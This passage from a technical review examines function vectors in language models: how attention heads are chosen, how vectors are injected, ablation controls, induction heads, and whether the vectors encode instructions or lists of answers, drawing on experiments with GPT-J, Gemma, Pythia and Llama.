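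The two methods mostly chose different heads, yet they reached similar accuracy when each task had its own list of heads. This is a reason not to treat a list of function-vector heads as the only place where a task resides. The results may also not carry over to prompts with examples, since Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions and examples mostly engaged different heads.

### Putting each output back in its own layer

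*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) lists the ten GPT-J heads used to build the function vector. Nine are in layers 8 to 15 and one is in layer 24. Todd and colleagues add the sum of their outputs at layer 9, so six of the ten outputs enter the model earlier than they would in a normal run, one of them by 15 layers.

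Todd and colleagues defend this by arguing that every head writes into the same residual stream and that nearby layers use it in similar ways. They cite work in which swapping adjacent layers changed little. The argument is reasonable for layers as close as 9 and 11 but weaker for layers as far apart as 9 and 24.

The alternative is to add each head's average at the layer where the head sits:

$$h'_k = h_k + \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A},\ \ell = k} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

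This distributed injection also removes the need to choose a layer. Todd and colleagues found that on GPT-J it typically matched the summed vector's best result. On bare queries, it did worse on French translation and better on past tenses.

Newer models seem to benefit more from distributed injection. Pham and colleagues found that it worked better than the summed vector in all three of their models, however they chose the heads. The gains were as large as 15.6 points, even though they added the summed vector at its best layer. Adler and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using six tasks and several ways of making the vectors. Accuracy averaged 57.0% with distributed injection and 44.2% with the summed vector.

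*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes another simplification, the equal weighting of heads in the sum. Its method learns a weight for each head and builds a separate vector for each layer from that layer's heads. This requires training, which Todd's recipe avoids.

With better methods, the scoring rule starts to matter. Pham and colleagues examined the 41 antonym queries that still failed with relevance propagation and distributed injection. In 17 of them, the model gave a synonym of the expected answer, such as "bad" where the answer key had "evil". In another nine, it produced a prefix, such as "non", that could have begun a valid antonym. If only the remaining 15 count as failures, accuracy is 96%.

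### Subtracting what a head usually does

A head's average output on antonym prompts includes whatever the head would write at a colon in any text. Adler and colleagues estimate this usual output and remove it. From ordinary web text, they measure how much attention a head pays on average from a colon to each kind of token, and what each kind of token typically supplies when the head attends to it. These two averages predict the head's normal contribution, which they call its mean field. The deviation for a task is

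$$r^{\ell h} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[z^{\ell h}_X\right] - \hat{z}^{\ell h}$$

where $z^{\ell h}_X$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at the final colon of task prompt $X$, and $\hat{z}^{\ell h}$ is the mean-field prediction for a colon.

The method ranks heads by the length of the deviation, on the theory that a head whose output is far from normal is responding to the examples. Once the web-text statistics exist, this ranking needs one run per prompt, with no shuffled labels or patching. The deviation can also be injected in place of the average output.

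Because choosing heads and making vectors are separate steps, Adler and colleagues could combine either step with its counterpart from Todd's method. They ran all four combinations on Gemma-2-2B, summing ten heads and adding the result to bare queries. Patching chose a separate set of heads for each task. These are the shares of 120 held-out queries that the model answered correctly:

| Task | Patching heads, average output | Patching heads, deviation | Mean-field heads, average output | Mean-field heads, deviation |
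|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

On five of the six tasks, combining the heads from one method with the vectors from the other gives the best score. On the sixth, capitals, such a combination ties with Todd's original method.

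The most consistent pattern is in the two columns for patching heads, where replacing the average output with the deviation never lowers accuracy and raises it from 0.07 to 0.38 on currencies. This looks like the benefit that Jorgensen and colleagues got from centring the whole hidden state, but applied to single heads. With the mean-field heads, the same change slightly lowers accuracy.

Neither way of choosing heads is reliable on its own. The mean-field heads are nearly useless for capitals and currencies, and the patching heads fail at French. Adler and colleagues point out that patching is weaker when the model can guess the answer despite the shuffled examples, because the probability of the right answer is then already high and a head has little room to raise it. Before any patching, that probability averaged 0.35 for antonyms but only 0.04 for French, so lack of room can't be why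 patching did worst on French.

How well mixtures work also depends on how the vectors are injected. When Adler and colleagues switched to distributed injection, the unmixed mean-field method scored highest on languages, at 0.60, and reached 0.71 on French. A mixture remained clearly ahead only for antonyms and currencies. Six tasks in one small model are too few to justify recommending any one combination.

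In GPT-J, the choice of ranking method hardly matters. Adler and colleagues repeated Todd's patching on three tasks and recovered seven or eight of the ten published heads each time. Their own ranking shared four to seven heads with the published list, and all the combinations of heads scored about the same on antonyms, capitals and past tenses. Ten heads chosen at random scored 0.00 to 0.01, so not just any ten heads will work.

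In Adler and colleagues' tests, GPT-J gave the right past tense every time with Todd's published heads, whereas Todd and colleagues had reported 19.7% accuracy. Adler and colleagues injected the vectors at twice their normal strength and used a different prompt layout, so the gap has no single known cause. Still, it suggests that a low score at one setting is not enough to conclude that the chosen heads don't encode the task.

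### Heads that work against the right answer

Todd's ranking keeps the heads that most raise the probability of the right answer, so heads that lower it are left out of the sum. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that heads that lower this probability are common among those that respond to the examples. The experiments used three small Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, and an artificial task. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits, each pair labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair.

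Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, then changed the rule while keeping the query fixed to see whether each head supported or opposed the right answer. Over six combinations of model and rule family, heads supported the right answer in 54 cases and opposed it in 27. Wang calls the supporting heads writers and the opposing heads cancellers. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. However, the models were poor at the task to begin with. The largest gain raised one model's accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4% on a question with two possible answers.

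The heads' roles also changed between tasks. One group of heads opposed the right answer under a digit rule but supported it when Wang tested them on antonyms. AIE averages over tasks, so it could give a low score to a head that matters a great deal for one task but does harm in another. This fits the finding of Pham and colleagues that patching catches up when each task has its own list of heads. Adler's ranking uses the length of the deviation and ignores its direction, so it can include a strong canceller in the sum.

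## What would show that a vector really carries the task?

An injected vector that makes a model answer "small" after "big →" does not necessarily carry the antonym task. Saying that it does combines four claims, and some of them can be true of a vector without the others.

| Claim | What it means for an antonym vector | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Inserting the vector makes the model give antonyms | Inject it into a prompt that doesn't show the task |
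| Necessity | The model needs the vector's source when it works from real examples | Disable the source and measure the loss of accuracy |
| Specificity | Other vectors of the same size don't have the same effect | Inject random vectors and vectors from other tasks |
| Identity | The vector encodes "opposite" and not another operation that gives the same answers on the test words | Use queries on which the two operations give different answers |

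Injection experiments like those of Hendel and Todd test whether adding a vector is enough to make a model perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt ran one on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They built function vectors from the top 2% of heads in each model and added them to shuffled-label prompts for 40 tasks. In most of the models, this recovered most of the accuracy that correct examples give. It failed in Pythia 2.8B, possibly because each head in that model outputs only 80 numbers, versus 128 in models of similar size.

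"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here because the rest of the model is still running. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) point out in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that recovering a behaviour by patching some heads doesn't prove that those heads could produce it alone. They also warn that removing heads may simply disrupt the model, and that patching heads can change an answer even when other components would preserve the behaviour without them. They therefore score every set of heads on both removal and recovery.

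### Removing the heads that supply the vector

A model might respond to a function vector but rely on something else when it is given real examples. The main alternative was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the current token is "Mrs", an induction head attends to "Dalloway" and makes it more likely to come next. Yin and Steinhardt trace the case for these heads to a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, which found that small models got better at using context at about the point in training when induction heads appeared, and got worse at it when the heads were removed.

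Yin and Steinhardt gave every attention head two scores. The function-vector score is the causal indirect effect that Todd and colleagues used to choose their heads. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how strongly the head attended, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Most heads in the top 2% on one score were not in the top 2% on the other, and in seven of the 12 models no head was in both groups. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

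Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all the tasks. This keeps the part of the output that is common to all the tasks and removes what differs between them, such as between giving antonyms and naming capitals. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, because using the same tasks for both would have favoured function-vector heads. Each test prompt contained ten correct examples.

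Ablating function-vector heads hurt performance most, but ablating induction heads also hurt it more than ablating random heads. The effects of ablating function-vector heads and induction heads converged as the number of ablated heads grew. This could have meant that both kinds matter, or that the two experiments were increasingly disabling the same heads.

Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, so the top 2% on each list is 20 heads. A researcher who disables the 50 strongest induction heads will probably also disable several of the 20 strongest function-vector heads, because the two scores are correlated. In ablation "with exclusion", the researcher skips those 20 and continues down the induction list until 50 heads are disabled. When disabling function-vector heads, the researcher skips the top 20 induction heads in the same way.

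The results changed when the ablations excluded heads that scored highly on both measures. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads then did about as little harm as ablating random heads, but ablating function-vector heads still caused a large loss of accuracy. The earlier conclusion that few-shot learning depends on induction heads may therefore have come from those shared heads.

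Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of metric the most important reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and argue that it measures something other than learning a task from examples. A model could do well on it by reusing names from earlier paragraphs, without learning a rule like "give the opposite". When they measured it on ordinary text, the ranking reversed in models with more than 345 million weights, where ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads.

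In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The difference grew with model size, so findings from models with one to three layers may not apply to larger models.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) found a larger role for induction heads in models they trained themselves, which had 0.13 billion to 1 billion weights. Removing the top induction heads from their ordinary 1-billion-weight model lowered its score on Todd's tasks by 19.5%, while removing random heads lowered it by 4.0%. But they don't describe sparing function-vector heads, so their experiment is more like Yin and Steinhardt's first than their second.

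They also trained models on text interspersed with repeated strings of random tokens, to encourage induction. This increased induction activity but didn't reliably improve few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion weights, ablating the top induction heads lowered the score by 14.5%, less than in the ordinary model. A head can therefore show a stronger induction pattern without the model depending on it more, which is a good reason to ablate heads as well as score them for induction.

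### Heads that change their role

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

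Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some function-vector heads have high induction scores that fall during training. The first is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more useful one. The second is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt think the second fits the ablations less well, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Removing induction heads during training would help decide between the explanations, but they did not try that.

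Duplicating or reusing a model's layers also seems to affect which heads it relies on. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with models that either duplicate layers during training or run the same layers several times. In the paper's main comparison of 3-billion-weight models, both alternatives depended more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than the ordinary model did, though function-vector heads remained important.

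### When an ablation shows nothing

If removing a head has no effect, the head may be unnecessary, or other heads may have compensated for its removal. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), disabling the five strongest induction heads never eliminated a model's ability to benefit from a repeated block of tokens, the ability that defines these heads. The loss ranged from 3.6% of the benefit in GPT-2 Large to 63.7% in another model. The 3.6% loss doesn't show that induction heads are irrelevant to copying in GPT-2 Large. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little for few-shot tasks could also result from compensation, although this is less likely because they disabled up to a fifth of all heads.

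Opposite effects from different heads can also cancel out in an ablation. In one of Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, removing the heads that support the right answer lowered its log-odds by 0.25, and removing the heads that oppose it raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed almost nothing, so a researcher who tried only that would have concluded that none of these heads mattered.

A large drop in accuracy may not be specific to the heads removed, since removing enough of any model will break it. The drop needs to be compared with the drop from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers. Li and colleagues did this in Pythia-410M after finding eight heads that responded to the counts of two symbols in artificial prompts. They then asked the model, in ordinary English, which of two states was supported by more reports. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy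 by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating matched random sets lowered it by 0.8.

Ablating a head removes everything it does, including work unrelated to the function vector. So Yin and Steinhardt's results are strong evidence that few-shot learning in ordinary models needs these heads, but weaker evidence that it needs the particular sum of average outputs that Todd and colleagues inject.

### Is a random vector a good enough control?

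The usual test of specificity is to inject a random vector of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have worked. Random vectors nearly always fail to make the model perform the task, but they are unlike anything the model produces, so outperforming them is easy. A vector from another task is a harder control because it also encodes general features of a task prompt, such as that a one-word answer comes next.

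*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, August 2026) used both controls to test whether an operation extracted from one set of symbols works on another. Its criteria were fixed before the final data became available. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and three sets of 16 symbols: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary strings. The operations were giving the next symbol, the previous one, or the mirror image, which turns the first symbol into the last.

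For a symbol $x$, Shan subtracts the hidden state under operation $A$ from the hidden state under operation $B$:

$$\Delta(A \to B, x) = h(B, x) - h(A, x)$$

Suppose $x$ is the number 3, $A$ is "next" and $B$ is "previous". Shan adds the difference to the model's state while the model computes which letter follows "i", normally "j". If the difference carries the change of operation, the output should move towards "h", the letter before "i". With letters numbered from a = 0, "i" is 8, five places past 3, so a leak of the source's answer, 2, would favour "c" instead.

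Shan tested 36 candidates, one for each combination of two wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six ordered pairs of operations. Shan used one dataset to choose the layers and test the candidates, then repeated the test on data that had been inaccessible until then. Five candidates passed the first round and three passed the second. The only one to pass both changed "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with the more explicit wording.

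One success in 36 makes the result look worse than it is, because some candidates counted as failures without a test of the vector. A candidate was eligible for the test only if the model could reliably perform the operations, and only 12 candidates met that condition in the first round and six in the second.

For the candidate that passed, the intervention produced 55% of the change expected from switching the operation in the prompt. Random vectors of the same length produced about 3%, and differences taken from the wrong pair of operations produced about 29%. With only the random control, nearly all of the effect would have looked specific to the operation.

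Shan's score may explain some of the 29%. It compares the probability of "h" with that of "j", so it rises whenever "j" becomes less likely, even if "h" doesn't become more likely. Many disturbances of the operation could make "j" less likely.

The result is narrow. Shan repeated the successful test with different intervention software and got the same estimates, which makes a programming error less likely but adds no evidence from other models or data. The criteria set in advance are in a private record, not a public registry. The experiment also uses a separate difference for each symbol, so it doesn't show that one fixed vector could carry the operation for all 16 symbols.

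### The right score from the wrong operation

A vector can be stable and raise accuracy well above the baseline, yet encode an operation the researcher didn't intend. A 2026 experiment found such vectors in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The task was to move forward by a fixed number of months, so a shift of five turns October into March. The researchers used Todd's method to make a function vector for each shift from 0 to 11.

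The evaluation used three checks. The first was a behavioural gate, which tested whether the model could do the task when its prompt included examples. The second was a split-half stability check, which compared two versions of each vector made from separate halves of the prompts. The third measured accuracy after the vectors were injected into prompts without examples. One group of vectors, made from examples that used only the months from September to December, passed all three checks. The two versions of each vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and injection raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%.

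But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that with these vectors the model mostly answered with a month next to the one in the query. With a shift of five and the query "October", it answered "September" or "November" instead of "March".

This didn't show in the average because a neighbouring month is the right answer for a shift of 1 or 11, and close to right for a shift of 0. Perfect scores on those three shifts and zero on the other nine would average 25%, so the actual average of 26% is little evidence that the vectors can move a month by five.

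The check that exposed the problem used only the nine shifts from 2 to 10, for which a neighbour is always wrong. It measured a margin, the share of outputs that were correct minus the share that were neighbours. The margin is +1 if the vector always performs the intended shift and −1 if it always gives a neighbour.

| Months used in the examples | Different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin after injection |
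|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The behavioural gate was misleading here. With fewer different months in the examples, the few-shot task was easier for the model, but the vectors encoded the wrong operation. The model had still inferred the right shift from the examples, because it applied it correctly to months that never appeared in them. Information about the size of the shift must therefore have reached the answer by a route that the vector didn't capture. Testing 672 combinations of settings, across layers and strengths, did not make any of these vectors perform the correct operation.

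The claim that the vectors encode a different operation may be too strong. Their outputs were split almost evenly between the month before and the month after, which suggests that they convey "a nearby month" but have lost the number. Either way, they don't encode the task the researchers intended. The experiment covers one model and one family of tasks, so we don't know how common such vectors are. The standard word tasks could hide similar errors. For example, a country-to-capital vector that meant "largest city" would give the right answer for France and Japan but the wrong one for Australia.

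### Can an injection work through an unused pathway?

Even a vector that produces exactly the right outputs may not work the way the model normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction within a model's activations. Their smallest example is a network that turns its input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output from them:

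$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the third number carries the signal. The first number is disconnected, because its weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if something changed it.

With an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). With an input of 5, it is (5, 0, 5). If we patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise together, the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used a difference in the disconnected number to activate the dormant one. The network therefore gives the same output as it would for an input of 5, although the number that normally carries the input is still 1.

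Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands milk to somebody, and it should name Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction in one feed-forward block to reverse this preference. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the figure dropped to 13.5%. Patching the whole block strengthened the preference by 8%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

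In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same test to $h_3$ in the small network, the number that obviously carries the signal. Removing the part that can't affect the output took away 80% of its effect, so the test would reject the correct answer too. They also argued that the GPT-2 direction was a poor choice, since it changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. In a further experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues thought such a direction was unlikely to work on other facts.

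The reply is convincing about the small network, where Makelov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on the choice of coordinates. It is less convincing about GPT-2. Several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that removes nearly half of a preference is important even if it rarely changes the top word. The GPT-2 experiment also used separate test sentences with different names and places, so overfitting to the training sentences can't easily explain the result.

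*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a way to measure the problem without deciding what counts as an illusion. It compares any learned direction with a patch that copies the whole state at the same place. The patch involves no training, so its effect comes from the network. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together have the opposite effect. In the GPT-2 example, the direction accounts for +47% and the whole block for −8%, so the rest of the block must contribute roughly −55%.

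Training that rewards ever larger effects tends to find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared. A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence that a learned direction represents the concept.

Task vectors and function vectors are less exposed to this problem than the directions in these experiments. Researchers add them to the residual stream, which every later layer at that token position reads from, so no earlier component can bypass the injection at that position. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found that a direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect after the same kind of test. Hendel's method also copies a whole state and trains nothing. Todd's method averages real head outputs, although it chooses the heads by the size of their effect.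 Vectors found by gradient descent need the most caution, because training can exploit any pathway that changes the answer. So do vectors injected at several times their measured size, because they can produce a state the model would never reach by itself.

### A checklist of controls

- Report accuracy without the vector on the same kind of prompt, and give scores for each task as well as the average.
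- Inject random vectors of the same length, and real vectors from other tasks, at the same layer and strength.
- Think of the most likely wrong operation, test queries on which it would give a different answer, and read the model's mistakes.
- Use varied examples when making the vector, and report how many different inputs they contain.
- Ablate the source heads on tasks that played no part in choosing them, spare heads that belong to a rival mechanism, and compare with random heads from the same layers.
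- Compare a trained vector with a patch that copies the whole state.
- Choose the layer, strength and pass mark before looking at the final test data.

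## Does the vector hold an instruction or an answer?

A vector could make a model complete "France →" with "Paris" in two ways. It could trigger a computation in which later layers take the country and find its capital. Or it could make the names of all capitals more likely, whatever the query, and the model's existing association between France and Paris would lead it to pick "Paris". In that case, the vector would hold no instruction, only a list of likely answers or a fixed shift from one group of words to another, as in word-vector arithmetic.

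### How a list of words can look like a task

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ just before the output matrix. Ignoring normalisation, the scores for the next word become

$$W_U(h + v) = W_U h + W_U v$$

The term $W_U v$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so the vector raises or lowers each word's score by the same amount after every query. That can be enough to produce right answers. In this invented example, the vector adds 3 to the score of every capital:

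| Next word | After "France →" | With vector | After "Japan →" | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Paris | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Tokyo | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Adding the vector makes the model name the right capital instead of repeating the country, although the vector contains nothing about France or Japan. High accuracy on capitals is therefore weak evidence that the vector holds an instruction.

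Antonyms are harder to produce with a vector that only boosts a list of possible answers. The list would contain both "big" and "small", because each is the antonym of some word. Boosting them equally would still leave "big" ahead of "small" after the prompt "big →".

### Word arithmetic inside a transformer

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something close to the deflationary view in a model's feed-forward blocks. They gave GPT2-Medium one example about France, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They examined its intermediate hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state to show which words it ranks highest. The top word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at layer 19, and layer 19's feed-forward block produced the change.

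They then tested whether the block's output would work on other countries, using nonsense prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China", and nothing in the prompt hints at capitals. When they replaced the usual feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with saved ones, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Those blocks could no longer look anything up, so the answer must have come largely from adding fixed vectors to a state that already represented China.

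Over the whole set of countries, the right capital became the top word only 21.3% of the time. The figure was 53.5% for uppercasing words and 7.8% for past tenses. In the most common failure, the vector had no real effect, but sometimes the model named an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. A vector that promotes cities in general would cause that kind of error. Merullo and colleagues also found that the mechanism applied only to one-to-one relations, a restriction it shares with older word embeddings.

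Merullo's vectors come from late feed-forward blocks and have little effect in early layers, while Todd's function vectors come from attention heads and lose nearly all their effect in late layers. Both could be part of one process, though neither paper tests this. A function vector would lead the middle layers to select an operation, and a late feed-forward block would then carry it out with a nearly fixed update. In that case, the deflationary view could be right about the last step for capitals and wrong about the function vector.

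*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that arithmetic on word meanings works well only in the part of a hidden state that concerns meaning. The state for "boat" also reflects that the word starts with "b", is spelled like "coat" and is a singular noun. So a simple offset that fails on whole hidden states might still work in a smaller subspace.

### Words that are each other's answers

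Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that any offset turning "big" into "small" and "small" back into "big" has to be zero. The same argument holds in any subspace where the two words' vectors still differ.

The argument holds even if exact equality isn't required and the answer only has to score higher than the alternatives. Suppose the model scores "big" 2 points above "small" after "big →", and "small" 2 points above "big" after "small →". A vector added just before the output matrix raises "small" relative to "big" by the same amount in both cases. If that amount is 3, "small" correctly leads by 1 point after "big →", but it also leads by 5 points after "small →", where the answer should be "big". No fixed change in scores can correct both, because the first case needs "small" raised by more than 2 points relative to "big" and the second needs it lowered by more than 2.

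Longer cycles lead to the same conclusion. An offset $a$ that moves each day of the week to the next would have to bring Sunday back to Sunday after seven additions, so $7a = 0$. Todd and colleagues made function vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from a mixture of days, months, letters and numbers, and added them at layer 9 of GPT-J:

| Query | No vector | "Next" vector | "Previous" vector |
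|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| December | December | January | November |
| z | z | a | y |

The two vectors also count against a weaker explanation, that a vector only stops the model from repeating the query, so the model outputs a closely related word instead. Monday and Saturday are both closely related to Sunday, and the two vectors reliably distinguish between them in these examples. But the table shows selected outputs, and the accuracy scores for these tasks also include numbers, which don't form a cycle. In the experiment on shifting months by a fixed number, other vectors do convey little more than "a nearby month".

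### Rebuilding a vector from its words

The logit lens can also decode a function vector directly, as if it were a hidden state. Todd and colleagues found that the capitals vector in GPT-J decodes to Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and the past-tense vector to words like "received" and "changed". These results seem to support the deflationary view, but the antonym vector decodes to words that evoke reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the French vector to meaningless symbols.

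To see whether the decoded words account for the effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to the same words. They started with the probabilities that the original vector gives to each word, kept the top $k$ words, and searched for a vector that reproduces those probabilities:

$$\hat{v}_{tk} = \arg\min_v \, \text{CE}(Q_{tk}, D(v))$$

Here $D(v)$ is the distribution over words that $v$ decodes to, $Q_{tk}$ is the original's distribution restricted to its top $k$ words, and CE is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch. The matches were nearly perfect. Todd and colleagues then used the rebuilt vectors on zero-shot prompts in place of the originals:

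| Task | Original vector | Same top 100 words | Same full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

A vector rebuilt to have the same top 100 words is almost useless for antonyms, capitalisation and French translation. Country capitals are the big exception. The rebuilt vector reaches 58.1% accuracy on them, compared with 83.2% for the original, so testing only capitals could easily give the false impression that function vectors are word lists. As in the invented example with Paris and Tokyo, promoting capitals in general is often enough when the model already links each country to its own capital. Plurals keep about half their accuracy, perhaps for a similar reason.

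The column for the full vocabulary is harder to interpret. A vector in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, and decoding turns them into about 50,000 scores. Matching all the scores exactly should therefore determine the vector's direction, so the rebuilt vector would be nearly the original. Decoding doesn't preserve the vector's length, because the normalisation step removes it, and the search has no term to keep it fixed. Differences in length, or small mismatches in the scores, may explain much of the remaining gap. They might also explain the odd result for capitals, where matching more words lowers accuracy from 58.1% to 29.0%, although both figures vary a lot between repetitions.

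The vectors also enter at an early-middle layer, so later layers can respond to features that hardly affect the decoded words. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a vector's top words don't determine what it does, but weaker evidence about what else the vector contains.

### Which words become more likely?

Todd and colleagues also compared each output word's log probability with and without the vector. For the query "South Africa", the capitals vector raised "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, which multiplies its probability by about 110. It raised "London" by only 1.3, or a factor of less than 4, even though "London" is among the words the vector decodes to. For "Syria", the largest rise was for "Damascus", at 4.9. For "static", the antonym vector promoted "flexible" and "dynamic".

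A fixed list can't do this, because it would favour the same words after every query. But the capitals vector may convey something closer to "a city in this country", with the capital usually ranked first because it appeared most often in the model's training data. The other words the vector promoted most for South Africa were the beginnings of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley, and for Syria they included Raqqa and Aleppo. "A city in this country" would still be an operation on the query, but a looser one than the task's name suggests.

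Accuracy can miss such effects. With the French vector, GPT-J got "wolf" wrong, yet the largest increase was for "lou", the beginning of "loup".

### Steering when the lens can't find the answer

If vectors only strengthen answers that the model was about to give, steering should work best where those answers are already visible in the hidden states. Nadaf tested this prediction with mean-difference vectors on 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion weights (the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). Nadaf applied the logit lens to runs without the vector and counted a task as decodable if, at the best layer, the right answer was among the top ten words in more than 10% of cases. A task counted as steerable if the vector brought accuracy above 10%.

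Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens found the answer but steering failed. This happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In 58, both succeeded, and in 1, both failed. Unexpectedly, steering worked in the other 10 although the lens failed. In the base version of Llama, the best capitals vector reached 88% accuracy, but the lens found the right capital in only 5.6% of cases.

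Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode computational instructions, not directions towards answers. The ten cases make it less likely that steering only slightly boosts a word that was already near the top, but a vector could still hold a list of possible answers. For a list of capitals to work, "Paris" only has to rank above the other capitals, which it could do while ranking 200th among all words. Ranking each right answer against the task's other possible answers would be a more direct test.

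Nadaf's vectors also decode to fragments such as "deo" and "aday", whereas Todd's capitals vector decodes to capitals. On average, correct answers to any query in the task make up 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 words, depending on the model. This difference from Todd's result may come from how Nadaf makes the vectors. The prompts without examples already name the task, so the subtraction cancels whatever they share with the example prompts, including the idea of a capital city.

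If the prompt already asks for a capital, the vector may only need to convey "answer straight away, in one word", rather than "give the capital". The base version of Llama named the capital on 8% of prompts without examples and on 84% with five examples. The examples are unlikely to have taught it the capitals, so they probably changed how it replied. Adding a plurals vector to a prompt such as "The capital of Peru is" would help to show whether the vector holds an instruction for the task or only for the form of the reply.

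### Stronger decoders

A middle layer may store the answer in a form that the output matrix can't use, so the logit lens can miss an answer that is present. Nadaf therefore tried a tuned lens, which adjusts each hidden state to resemble a final-layer state before decoding it. The tuned lens made only one of the undecodable cases decodable, and barely, raising the score for first letters in the chat version of Llama from 4.7% to 12.8%.

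This version of the tuned lens can only rescale and shift each number in the state separately, so it would miss an answer stored in a different set of directions. This restriction weakens the negative result, rather than strengthening it as Nadaf argues, because a decoder's failure is less informative when the decoder can detect less.

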